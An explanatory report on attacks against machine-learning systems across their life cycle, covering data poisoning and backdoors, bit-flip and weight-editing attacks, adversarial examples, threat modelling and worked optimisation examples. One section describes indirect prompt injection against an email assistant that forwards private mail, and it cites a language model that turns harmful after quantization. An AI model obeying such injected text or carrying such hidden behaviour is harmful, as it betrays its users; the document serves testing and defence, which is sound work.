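# Attacks on machine learning across the life cycle: backdoors, weight changes and adversarial inputs

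## How a model is built and used, and the three ways to attack it

Machine learning produces software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make software that can tell a panda from an ostrich, engineers collect labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the software labels most of the pictures correctly. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how someone can make such software fail on purpose, and how its owners can prevent that. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes known cases, including stop signs that a vision system classified as speed-limit signs. These attacks exploit what the software has learned from data, so a program with no ordinary bugs can still be vulnerable. Attackers can interfere at three points: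 the training, the finished model, and the model's input.

### A model, its weights and its gradient

An image classifier is a program that receives a picture and returns the name of the thing in it. ResNet-18, a network that appears often in this literature, sorts pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection with 1.2 million training images. It receives each picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The network combines these, layer by layer, with millions of its own numbers, called weights. It then produces a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the answer. Training changes only the weights, not the program code, so the weights hold everything the network has learned.

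To train the network, engineers need a measure of how wrong an answer is: the loss function. The usual choice for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A panda picture that gets "panda" with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1; with probability 0.01 the loss is about 4.6. The gradient is the list of slopes of this loss, one for each weight: how fast the loss rises when that weight rises a little. Training computes the gradient on a batch of labelled pictures and moves every weight a small step the other way,

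new weight = old weight − step size × slope,

then goes on to the next batch, many thousands of times over.

The same mathematics also gives the slope of the loss for each pixel of the input, or for each stored bit of a weight. An attacker who can compute those slopes knows which small changes do the most damage, and uses them to increase the loss that training reduces. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this to develop a fast way of altering pictures. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, applied a similar method to the bits in a computer's memory.

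### Five stages, and who handles the model at each

In *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) divide the life of a model into five stages. The division is useful because the parties handling the data and the model change from stage to stage.

In this report, pre-training means gathering and cleaning data. People who build language models use the word for the first and largest training run, which here belongs to the next stage. Developers often download open datasets from unverified sources or buy them from suppliers. No one inspects every picture in a dataset of a million, and even someone who did would have trouble telling malicious noise from random noise.

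In the training stage, the person who chooses the loss function and algorithm and runs them is often not the model's owner. Training is expensive, so owners hand it to an outside platform or start from a model that another party has already trained. In federated learning, many participants train on their own data and send updates to a central server, so no single party controls the whole process. A dishonest trainer can interfere in many ways. One attack in the survey by Wu and colleagues changes the order of the training examples without altering any picture or label.

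After training, the model is a file, and anyone with permission to write to it can directly set the weights to any value.

Deployment loads the weights as bits into the memory of a phone, camera or server. The operator now controls the device, but other people's programs may run on it too. An attacker at this stage has to cause physical faults that flip individual bits in memory, because they cannot edit the file. The best-known such fault is Rowhammer, in which rapid access to one row of memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. Rakin and colleagues worry particularly about phones and small connected devices, because these often lack the integrity checks of large computing systems.

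Inference is the everyday use of the model to produce answers from inputs. An attacker at this stage may be just a user. Attacks from earlier stages also take effect during inference, when the model receives an input that triggers them.

Other documents divide the life cycle into fewer stages. For classifiers of this kind, Vassilev and colleagues use only two, training and deployment, and their "deployment" includes what Wu and colleagues call inference.

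### The three families

An attacker creates a **backdoor** by changing the training data or the training procedure. The model then handles ordinary inputs correctly but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains the trigger, such as a small sticker in the corner of a picture. The usual method is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds altered examples to the training set and the victim trains the model. Poisoning is the broader term, because some attackers poison data without a trigger, only to make the model worse. A backdoor attacker has to act twice, first to plant the behaviour and later to present the trigger.

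A **weight attack** begins with a properly trained model. The attacker changes some of its weights by editing the file or flipping bits in memory. Some weight attacks force a wrong answer on one particular picture, which the attacker leaves unchanged. Others make the model respond to a trigger, so that in use it behaves just like a backdoored model. Wu and colleagues call it a backdoor if the weights came from corrupted training, and a weight attack if someone modified a sound model. Assessors need this distinction because searching the training data won't reveal tampering that happened after training. Names in the literature don't always follow it. Wu and colleagues point to a "handcrafted backdoor" that is a weight attack by their definition, and the NIST taxonomy puts malicious changes to a model's parameters under "model poisoning".

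An **adversarial example** is an input altered to make a model give a wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a network that correctly labels a picture of a panda, then mislabels a second picture that a human cannot tell from the first. Many security researchers call this kind of attack evasion. The attack does not change the model, so everyone else's inputs get the same answers as before.

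All three families of attack are meant to make a model answer wrongly. An attacker may instead want, for example, to copy a model that its owner sells access to (model extraction) or to find out whether a certain person's medical record was in the training data (membership inference). Vassilev and colleagues class these as privacy compromises, separate from attacks on the correctness of answers. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, also list the extraction of models and of training data as attacks in their own right. The three families do not cover these attacks, so a classifier that withstood every backdoor, weight attack and adversarial example could still leak its training data.

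### White-box and black-box access

A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and can therefore compute gradients. Under the strict NIST definition, the attacker also knows the training data. A black-box attacker sends inputs and sees at most the model's answers, which may come with probabilities or consist of only the winning label. "Gray-box" cases fall between the two, for instance when an attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

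An attacker who can download a model has white-box access to it. Assuming the same access can look unfair for a service that keeps its model secret, but Vassilev and colleagues defend the assumption as a test against the worst case.

Knowing a model's weights is separate from being able to change them. The bit-flip attacks in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) assume that the attacker has the full model, knows where each weight sits in memory and can flip any bit there. But Wu and colleagues also describe a weight attack in which the attacker needs to know only the model's architecture. The attacker trains a narrow network that reacts to a trigger, then writes it over a matching slice of the victim model without reading the weights it replaces.

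### What testers count

Two measures describe the outcome of an attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right. In experiments by Rakin and colleagues, ResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of 69.8% on ImageNet. Neither measure is very informative without the other. For example, an attack that makes a classifier label every input "ostrich" has a perfect success rate if the attacker wanted that label, but clean accuracy falls so low that the model's owner will soon notice.

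Bai and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 with eight-bit weights by flipping bits in those weights. Their attack on a single chosen picture succeeded every time, flipping 7.37 bits on average and lowering accuracy on other inputs by 0.09%. When they also used a trigger, the attack succeeded 95.63% of the time with an average of 3.4 flips, and accuracy fell by 0.05%.

Effort has its own measure in each family:

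- **Poisoned samples** are the training examples that the attacker has added or altered. Papers give either the number or the poisoning ratio, the number divided by the size of the training set. The two can leave very different impressions: one per cent of ImageNet's training images is 12,000 pictures.
- **Flipped bits** measure a weight attack on memory. Some authors count every flip, others count the bits that differ at the end, and the results can diverge. In one trial by Rakin and colleagues the attack made 23 flips but left only 21 bits changed, because it flipped one of them back. The count matters in practice because flipping takes time and can cause suspicious activity on the machine.
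- **The perturbation budget**, usually written ε, is the largest change to an input that the attacker may make. It may limit the change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) or the total change, as the square root of the summed squares (the ℓ2 norm). A budget without its norm is uninterpretable.
- **Queries** are the inputs that a black-box attacker sends before succeeding. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 to fool a classifier, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

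### From spam filters to memory faults

Spammers were attacking machine-learning filters before most researchers studied such attacks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers were already adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up incriminating words with stray punctuation. The paper models the contest as a game in which the adversary incurs a penalty for each change to a message. The adversary alters mail that reaches a finished filter, so these altered messages would now be called adversarial examples.

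Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University described poisoning of a filter's training mail in a technical report the same year. They added common English words to spam, and the filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, the 2006 review by Graham-Cumming that reports these figures, concluded that the danger was real but either impractical or possible to defeat. The words went into the test messages as well as the training messages, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of poisoning alone. That may be one reason why sources date the first poisoning attacks differently. Vassilev and colleagues place them in 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008, against spam filters. Much stronger evidence was available by 2008,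 when *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the SpamBayes filter's training messages could make it useless.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that deep networks, those with many layers, are also vulnerable. They coined the term "adversarial examples" and searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a picture to a class they chose. The network labelled a whole set of randomly chosen photographs as "ostrich" after each was altered too slightly to notice. The changes they found did far more damage than random noise. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel brought accuracy to zero, while accuracy was still 51% under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left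 the digits hardly readable. Many of the altered pictures also fooled a second network, even one trained on a separate set of pictures, so black-box attackers could prepare their inputs on a model of their own.

Attention returned to training with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), in which the researchers played a dishonest contractor. They built backdoored classifiers for handwritten digits and US street signs that performed well on the examples a customer holds back to check the work (validation data), so the classifiers would have passed an ordinary acceptance test.

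Rakin and colleagues introduced the bit-flip attack two years later. Others had already used Rowhammer against networks with floating-point weights, which are fragile because flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight can make it enormous and wreck the network. Weights stored as small integers are much more robust because their range is limited. Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in a ResNet-18 with such weights and lost less than 1% of accuracy, so a reliability test with random memory faults would have passed the network. When they used gradients to choose the bits, flipping 13 out of 93 million reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is equivalent to random guessing among 1,000 classes.

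## Setting out what the attacker can reach, know and want

A threat model describes what an attacker can reach, know and want. Testers should write it first, because it determines which tests to run and which results count as failures. Without a threat model, testers can miss deliberate attacks. The BadNets classifiers would have passed an acceptance test that didn't include the attacker's trigger, and the network ruined by 13 chosen bit flips would have passed a test with random memory faults.

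### Writing a threat model

A threat model can fit in a paragraph, as in this example: "The attacker can add up to 100 pictures, with labels of their choice, to a public photo collection before a company downloads it. They know the company will train an image classifier on the collection, but they never see the model. They want the classifier to label every picture with a yellow sticker 'ostrich', while its accuracy on clean pictures stays within one percentage point of normal." This is specific enough for a tester to build the attack and for a reader to object that 100 pictures is too few. Nobody can test a claim like "robust to poisoning" without these details.

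Papers that publish attacks often state what the attacker can reach, know and want. Bai and colleagues make generous assumptions about their bit-flipping attacker, who knows the model completely and has a few ordinary pictures, but has no access to the training data or the training process. The attacker wants the model to put the attacked pictures in a target class and classify the rest correctly.

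A description of the attacker should also state the attacker's limits. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) note that threat models differ in the number of queries, the computing power and the kinds of input change they allow. Some allow only tiny changes to pixels, while others allow physical alterations that someone could make to a real object. Tekeste and colleagues recommend comparing results only under the same limits.

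### Access at each stage

A person who slips pictures into a dataset and a contractor who runs the whole training both plant backdoors, but they have very different access. For planning tests it therefore helps to divide the three families into six attacks:

| Attack | Stage | Object changed | Access needed | Knowledge needed | What the victim could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Pre-training | Some training examples, perhaps their labels | A way to get examples into the dataset | Roughly what the victim will train, and on which data | Odd examples or wrong labels, if anyone looks |
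| Controlled training | Training | Data, loss function, code or order of examples | Running the training, or supplying code for it | Everything, since the attacker makes the model | Very little: the model passes ordinary tests |
| Edited weights | Post-training | The model file | Permission to write to the file | Between the architecture alone and every weight | A file that no longer matches its recorded hash |
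| Flipped bits | Deployment | Weights in memory | A way to cause memory faults on the machine running the model | Usually every weight and its place in memory | Suspicious memory activity; the file on disk stays intact |
| Altered input, white-box | Inference | One input | A way to submit the input | Weights and architecture | Perhaps only the wrong answer |
| Altered input, black-box | Inference | One input | A way to submit inputs and, usually, see answers | Nothing beyond the answers | Many similar queries in the log |

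A hash is a short number computed from a file, and in practice it changes if anyone alters the file. Engineers who record a model file's hash can recompute it before loading the model to detect edits made since. This check does not detect bits that flip in memory after the model is loaded.

A planted trigger has no effect until someone includes it in an input to the model. An assessor who finds that an outsider can add training data should therefore also check whether the same outsider can get an input to the finished model.

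Who assigns the labels also matters. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared platform but antivirus software labels them. Attacks that don't require control over the labels, called "clean-label" attacks, typically need more poisoned samples but rest on a more realistic assumption about access.

The attacker's goal affects what the victim notices. Routine accuracy monitoring catches poisoning that makes a model worse on everything, but it usually misses a backdoor. A person may still become suspicious if a visible trigger recurs in many pictures with the same label. Wu and colleagues describe several ways attackers avoid this, such as blending the trigger faintly into each picture.

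### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues first divide systems into predictive AI, which outputs a label or a number, and generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. They then classify each attack by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attack on a predictive system can have three goals. An availability breakdown prevents other people from getting timely and reliable service. An integrity violation makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants. A privacy compromise reveals restricted information about the training data or the model. Attacks on generative systems can also have a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs.

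For predictive systems, the capabilities are control of training data, model parameters, test inputs and source code, plus the ability to send queries. The sixth listed capability, label limit, is a restriction that prevents the attacker from choosing the labels. The list for generative systems retains training data control, model control and queries, and adds resource control, which is the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read while it works.

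The five-stage division by Wu and colleagues is better for finding where someone could interfere, because it separates gathering data from training, and a file on disk from weights in memory. The two stages in the NIST taxonomy merge these, but the taxonomy keeps part of the distinction by listing control of data and control of source code as separate capabilities.

The NIST taxonomy is better for describing what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues define every attack as one that produces a wrong answer, which leaves out energy-latency attacks, where a user sends inputs that make the model consume far more time and electricity. The five stages also group a hostile instruction typed by a user with one hidden in a web page, because both arrive at inference. In the NIST taxonomy, typing the instruction requires query access and hiding it in a web page requires resource control, so the attackers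 may be different people.

Weight attacks fit the NIST taxonomy awkwardly. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as an attack on the training stage, but describe model poisoning, their category for edited model files, as an attempt to modify a trained model. Their index of attacks has no entry for bit flips, so a team that uses it as a checklist will not test for them. They mention Rowhammer only as a way to steal information about a model, and their glossary defines it by the secrets it reveals. They may omit bit flips because they leave attacks on the underlying computing platform to traditional cybersecurity.

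### Newer standards

The March 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues was still NIST's current edition in early December 2026. NIST has announced a correction to the page where the index of attacks begins, so anyone citing the attack identifiers should check for an update.

NIST is also turning the taxonomy into security requirements. The project has been called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* since October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, and an overlay is a selection from it adapted to one kind of system. In a draft outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) proposed linking each control to the taxonomy's attack identifiers and included threat modelling among the controls. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027.

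The outline divides the life cycle into training, deployment and maintenance, while Tekeste and colleagues divide it into data collection, training, evaluation and deployment. Maintenance is a useful addition for any system that its owners retrain on new data, since each update gives attackers another chance to poison it. The real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues list all involved systems that kept learning after release.

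*ISO/IEC 27090*, an international standard published on 14 October 2026, covers security threats to AI systems throughout their life cycle (ISO/IEC, 2026). It is for organisations of every size that develop or use these systems. According to a commentary by the company IsecT (2026), an annex maps attacks to life-cycle stages and assets, much like the "stage" and "object changed" columns above. IsecT also observes that the standard largely disregards insiders. A team that starts from the standard will have to add them, since they appear in several rows of the tables that follow.

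### A hospital's X-ray classifier

A hypothetical hospital wants to sort chest X-rays into urgent and routine, so that radiologists read the urgent ones first. Its engineers download an open image classifier and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on the hospital's own X-rays, labelled by its radiologists. They run the fine-tuned model on a GPU (a processor suited to the arithmetic involved), which they rent from a cloud company and share with several other customers.

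An attacker might want to get one patient's urgent X-ray labelled as routine (an integrity violation) or to make the sorting useless (an availability breakdown).

| Attack | What would change | Who could reach it | What they could know | What the hospital could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Pictures used for the downloaded model, or the hospital's X-rays | Contributors to the public pictures; staff who can write to the X-ray archive | Contributors: nothing about the hospital. Staff: its data and labels | Labels that a second radiologist disputes; nothing in public pictures it never sees |
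| Controlled training | The downloaded model | Its maker, or a supplier of training software | The whole model before fine-tuning | Good accuracy, as expected |
| Edited weights | The downloaded file or the fine-tuned one | The download site; administrators at the hospital or cloud company | Every weight in a file they can open | A changed hash, if engineers recorded the right one |
| Flipped bits | Fine-tuned weights in GPU memory | Perhaps another customer on the same GPU, depending on the hardware | The public starting weights; the final ones only after a leak | Lower accuracy until someone reloads the model, or one wrong answer |
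| Altered input, white-box | One X-ray file | Someone who handles files between scanner and classifier | Everything, if they have also obtained the final weights | An urgent case in the routine queue, once a radiologist reads it |
| Altered input, black-box | One X-ray file | The same people, or a clinic that sends in X-rays | The public starting model and any answers they see | Repeated, nearly identical X-rays |

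Most outsiders would have gray-box access, because they can download the starting model but not the fine-tuned one. The hospital cannot assume that its own training removed any backdoor from the downloaded model. Vassilev and colleagues describe "latent" backdoors designed to survive when the victim retrains the last few layers on clean data. A matching hash does not rule out a backdoor either, since it proves only that the hospital received the file that the maker published.

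### An assistant that reads incoming mail

The second system is an office assistant built on a large language model, which takes in text and writes a continuation. The provider runs the model on its own servers. The assistant reads each incoming email, summarises it for the employee, and can send or forward messages.

Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence inside an email can work as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. The victim is often the employee using the assistant. Their examples include an email that makes the assistant forward private mail to the attacker, and one that makes it send similar malicious messages to everyone in the contact list.

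| Attack | What would change | Who could reach it | What they could know | What the company could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Web text or human feedback that the provider trains on | Anyone who publishes pages the provider collects; people who supply feedback | Little about the finished model | Nothing until an email contains the trigger |
| Controlled training | The language model | The provider's staff or suppliers | Everything | Nothing in ordinary use |
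| Edited weights | The provider's model file | The provider's staff, or an intruder in its systems | Every weight | A change in behaviour without an announced update |
| Flipped bits | Weights in the provider's servers | Someone who can run programs on those servers, if the hardware permits | Probably little, unless the weights leak | Strange answers, perhaps for other customers too |
| Altered input, white-box | The text of an email | Any sender | The provider's weights, if an insider leaks them | Odd strings of characters in the email |
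| Altered input, black-box | The text of an email | Any sender | How the product behaves, from an account of their own | Instructions in the email, unless hidden; unexpected forwarding in the log |

An outside attacker without the provider's weights can search for a hostile text on an open model, then try it on the closed one. Vassilev and colleagues report that such texts can transfer. The attacker may never see the assistant's answers, so counting queries to the victim's assistant could miss most of the preparation.

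The perturbation budget doesn't suit the assistant well either. An attacker who alters an X-ray has to keep it looking like the same X-ray, while the author of an email can write whatever they like. A threat model for the assistant should instead state where the attacker can place text, how much they can place, and what the assistant can do after reading it.

### Powers nobody has

Testers can make almost any attack succeed by assuming a powerful enough attacker. Suppose a report on the X-ray classifier gives a 100% success rate for an attack that flips bits in the weights, but the tester flipped them with a program that had full control of the model. The result shows how fragile the weights are, but it does not show that another customer of the cloud company could flip the same bits.

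Reports often make this error in a sentence that begins "we assume the attacker can" and doesn't identify a person or a route. They may also omit the effort the attack requires, or assume an implausible amount. Vassilev and colleagues note, for example, that attacks meant to degrade a model trained by federated learning usually require control of a large percentage of the participants. Another warning sign is an attacker with an easier option. Someone who can write anything to the classifier's memory could probably change the answer from "urgent" to "routine" without changing the weights.

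Generous assumptions about the attacker are still useful for a worst-case test. If a well-designed attack fails with full knowledge of the weights, the same attack is unlikely to succeed with less. Secret details of a model can also leak. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker who extracts a model can go on to attacks that need white-box or gray-box knowledge. The report should label the result of a test with generous assumptions "worst case" and present it beside a test that uses only powers some identifiable person has.

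### Stages nobody tested

Teams tend to test what they already have. The hospital's engineers have a finished classifier, so they alter some X-rays, measure the errors and call the system robust without examining the download or the shared GPU. The company with the mail assistant may test only what its own employees could type, although the hostile text would come from outside.

This error is easy to find by comparing the report with the six rows. Every attack in the report starts at the same stage, and the other stages are missing or marked "trusted" or "out of scope" without evidence, yet the conclusion covers the whole system. Vassilev and colleagues observe that, for generative AI, different organisations often gather the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application, so each can test its own part well while gaps remain between the parts.

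A team that tests the right model may still test a different version from the one it deploys. Engineers often quantize a model before deployment, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a language model appears harmless at full precision but becomes harmful after quantization with widely used methods, so testing only the original file would miss the harm.

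Hospitals cannot inspect every picture used to train a downloaded model, and few companies can examine a cloud provider's servers. They can still keep those rows in the table, mark them "not tested", and name who could supply the evidence. The model's maker could provide it for the training data, and the cloud provider for the memory and for who else uses the GPU.

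## Writing the three attacks as one optimisation problem

An attacker described by a threat model still has to find a sticker, pixel change or bit flip that works. Attackers usually do this by optimisation. They define a number that is low when the attack succeeds, then search for the change that makes it lowest. Wu and colleagues wrote one formula for this number that covers backdoors, weight attacks and adversarial examples, which researchers had developed almost independently of one another. They published the journal version of this framework in May 2026. Each family of attacks keeps some terms of the formula and drops others, and the terms it keeps are the things a tester has to measure.

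### Three conditions and one sum

Let x be an ordinary input, y its correct label and w the weights of a properly trained model. Let f_w(x) be the answer that a model with weights w gives to x. The attacker may replace x with an altered input x′, or w with altered weights w′, and wants the attacked input to get the label y′.

Wu and colleagues define an attack by three conditions. Stealthiness (S) means that the change to the input or the weights is small. Benign consistency (C) means that ordinary inputs still get their correct labels. Adversarial inconsistency (I) means that the attacked input gets an answer a human would call wrong. Each condition becomes a penalty, which is low when the attack meets the condition, and the attacker solves

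minimise over x′ and w′: S + C + I.

Each penalty has two versions, so the full formula has six terms. L in the table is a loss function such as cross-entropy.

| Term | Definition | High when | Backdoor | Weight attack | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_x | Distance from x to x′ | The input changes a lot | Kept | Kept if there is a trigger | Kept |
| S_w | Distance from w to w′ | The weights change a lot | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
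| C_A | L(f_w′(x), y) | The altered model gets ordinary inputs wrong | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| C_B | L(f_w(x), y) | The original model gets ordinary inputs wrong | Dropped | Constant | Constant |
| I_A | L(f_w′(x′), y′) | The altered model doesn't give the attacker's label | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| I_B | L(f_w(x′), y′) | The original model doesn't give the attacker's label | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |

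In practice, each term also has a multiplier, λ, that sets how much it counts relative to the others. Wu and colleagues also allow some optional terms, including one that compares the outputs of the altered and original models on the same ordinary input.

### An adversarial example by hand

A classifier with two inputs, a and b, is small enough to attack by hand. Its weights are (2, −1), so its score is 2a − b. It labels a point positive if the score is above zero and negative if it is below zero, and assigns no label if it is exactly zero. The point (1, 1) scores 1 and (3, 1) scores 5, so both are labelled positive. The point (0, 1) scores −1 and is labelled negative. All three labels are correct.

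Someone who makes an adversarial example cannot touch the weights. S_w is therefore zero, and there is no altered model for C_A and I_A to describe. That leaves

minimise over x′: S_x + λ I_B.

Suppose the attacker wants (1, 1) to have a negative score and may change each input by at most 0.4. The slopes of the score are the weights, 2 for a and −1 for b, so the attacker lowers a by 0.4 and raises b by 0.4. The result is (0.6, 1.4), which scores 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, a fall of 0.4 × (2 + 1) = 1.2. Any budget above one third is enough to make this point's score negative, while (3, 1) needs a budget above five thirds. In a deep network the slopes change as the input moves, so a single step like this may fail, and later methods take several smaller steps.

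The attacker can also turn either term into a hard limit. With a fixed budget, they minimise I_B to find out whether an attack exists within it. Attackers who see only the winning label often require a wrong answer instead and minimise S_x, which gives the smallest change they can find. The same classifier can therefore give a result of "0.4 is enough" under the first approach and "just over one third is enough" under the second.

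C_B does not affect the search, because it depends on x, y and w, which the attacker does not change. Wu and colleagues use it to exclude inputs that the original model already gets wrong, setting it to zero if the model classifies x correctly and to infinity otherwise. Testers should exclude these inputs too, so that they do not attribute the model's ordinary errors to the attack. The ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 69.8%, for example, misclassifies 30.2% of its pictures without any attack.

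The adversarial-example equation in the January 2024 preprint by Wu and colleagues has a misprint. It uses the symbol for the distance between weights where the symbol for the distance between inputs belongs. Their summary of the terms has the right form.

### A weight attack by hand

Now the attacker leaves (1, 1) as it is and changes the weights. Without a trigger x′ equals x, so S_x is zero and the problem becomes

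minimise over w′: S_w + λ₁ C_A + λ₂ I_A.

C_A appears here because altered weights affect everyone's inputs, whereas an altered input affects only itself.

Suppose a device stores each weight in four bits, in two's complement, a standard format for signed whole numbers. The bits are worth −8, 4, 2 and 1, so the weight 2 is 0010, and −1 is 1111, because −8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = −1. There are eight possible single-bit flips. In the table, each flip has a penalty of 1 for the flip itself, plus 10 for every other point that the classifier now gets wrong, plus 10 if the result for (1, 1) is not negative.

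| Bit flipped | Weights afterwards | Scores of (1, 1), (3, 1), (0, 1) | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, −1) | 1, 5, −1 | 10 |
| −8 bit of the weight 2 | (−6, −1) | −7, −19, −1 | 11 |
| 4 bit of the weight 2 | (6, −1) | 5, 17, −1 | 11 |
| 2 bit of the weight 2 | (0, −1) | −1, −1, −1 | 11 |
| 1 bit of the weight 2 | (3, −1) | 2, 8, −1 | 11 |
| −8 bit of the weight −1 | (2, 7) | 9, 13, 7 | 21 |
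| 4 bit of the weight −1 | (2, −5) | −3, 1, −5 | 1 |
| 2 bit of the weight −1 | (2, −3) | −1, 3, −3 | 1 |
| 1 bit of the weight −1 | (2, −2) | 0, 4, −2 | 11 |

The flip that turns −1 into −3 makes the model misclassify only (1, 1). The flip that turns 2 into 0 makes it misclassify both (1, 1) and (3, 1), so it has a higher penalty than doing nothing. Without the multiplier of 10, each fault would count 1. Doing nothing would then have a penalty of 1, the same as a perfect attack, so no flip would lower the penalty.

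Changing −1 to −5 also works. It takes one flip, as does changing −1 to −3, so the two attacks are equally good if S_w counts flips. If S_w measures the size of the change, −3 is better (a change of 2 instead of 4). It also leaves (3, 1) further from a wrong answer. Papers that define S_w differently can therefore recommend different attacks on the same model.

The formula is the same for someone editing the model file, but the weights can take any value the file format allows. Changing −1 to −2.1 gives (1, 1) a score of −0.1 and is a smaller change than either successful flip. According to Wu and colleagues, the restriction to stored bits is the main difference between the two problems.

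### A backdoor by hand

For the backdoor, the classifier gets a third input, c, which is 1 if a picture has a yellow sticker and 0 otherwise. No clean training picture has the sticker.

The perceptron rule, one of the oldest training procedures, is simple enough to follow by hand. It starts with all weights at zero and goes through the examples in turn. Whenever the score is zero or has the wrong sign, it adds the inputs of a positive example to the weights, or subtracts the inputs of a negative one. It stops after a full pass without mistakes. On the clean points, in the order (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0), (3, 1, 0), it arrives at the weights (2, −1, 0). The weight on c stays at zero because c is zero in every clean point.

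The attacker now inserts one poisoned example, (3, 1, 1) labelled negative, just before (3, 1, 0). The rule misclassifies the poisoned example in each of the first six passes and subtracts 1 from the weight on c each time. In the seventh pass it makes no mistakes and stops at (2, −1, −6). Pictures without the sticker keep their scores of 1, 5 and −1. The sticker lowers every score by 6, so (1, 1, 1) scores −5 and (3, 1, 1) scores −1. The weight on c has to be below −5 because the sticker must make even the highest clean score, 5, negative.

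Training built this model from scratch, so there is no earlier sound model for it to stay close to, and S_w drops out. An attacker who runs the training solves

minimise over x′ and w′: S_x + λ₁ C_A + λ₂ I_A,

where C_A is an average over ordinary examples and I_A an average over examples with the trigger. C_A explains why an acceptance test on clean pictures finds nothing. The attacker has minimised the very error that such a test measures.

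### How the families connect

In a linear classifier, adding δ to an input x changes its score from w·x to w·x + w·δ. (The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.) To make both positive points negative with the same δ, the attacker needs w·δ below −5.

The attacker can achieve this in two ways. The first is to take the clean weights as given and look for δ. The change (−2, 2) works, since 2 × (−2) − 2 = −6, and it gives the two points the same scores as the sticker did, −5 and −1. Researchers call a change that works on many inputs a universal adversarial perturbation. The second is to choose δ first, as a sticker, and use training to produce weights that react to it. A fixed trigger is therefore a shared perturbation that the attacker chose in advance. Some backdoor attacks in the survey by Wu and colleagues combine the two by computing a universal perturbation on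 an existing model and then using it as the trigger for poisoning.

An assessor who finds a small change that sends many inputs to the same label has not proved tampering, since such a change can also exist for an untampered model.

The equivalence covers only triggers that are the same on every input. Wu and colleagues also describe triggers that differ from picture to picture, and triggers that are already part of the scene, such as a racing stripe on a car. With the racing stripe, the attacker changes only the training label, so there is no perturbation and S_x is zero.

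A weight attack with a trigger is even closer to a backdoor. After clean training, the weight on c is stored as 0000. Flipping its −8 bit and its 2 bit gives 1010, which is −6, so the attacked model is identical to the one the poisoned example produced. An assessor couldn't tell from the weights alone which attack had happened, and would need the training data or a trusted copy of the weights from before deployment. Flipping only the −8 bit would also work, because the resulting weight of −8 still makes both positive points negative when the sticker is there.

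In the formula, tampering with training and changing the weights directly differ only in S_w, the penalty for moving away from a sound model. This may be why researchers disagree about what counts as a backdoor. Bai and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, use "backdoor" only for tampering with training. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) also includes direct changes to the weights, under the name "weights-oriented backdoor attacks". An assessor who reads that a model "has no backdoor" should ask which definition the tester used.

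*How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (2021) uses a form of the optional term that compares outputs on ordinary inputs. Its method, logit anchoring, keeps the model's raw scores on clean data near their original values while inserting the backdoor. On three vision tasks and two language tasks, the resulting models behaved more like the clean ones than models made with BadNets and three other methods did. Even comparing raw scores with a trusted copy may therefore reveal little. The paper also reports that backdoors inserted through small weight changes were harder to detect or remove.

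### A data poisoner does not choose the weights

The formula for the backdoor has the attacker choosing both x′ and w′. This is right for a dishonest contractor who runs the training, but someone who slips pictures into a public dataset chooses only the pictures. The victim's training then chooses the weights. This makes the problem two-level, with one optimisation inside another:

attacker: minimise over P the sum S_x + λ₁ C_A(ŵ) + λ₂ I_A(ŵ),

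victim: ŵ = the weights that minimise the training loss on D and P together.

Here P is the set of poisoned examples, D is the clean training data, and ŵ denotes the resulting weights. C_A and I_A now measure the errors of a model with weights ŵ. The attacker can influence ŵ only through P, and has to predict what the victim will do with P.

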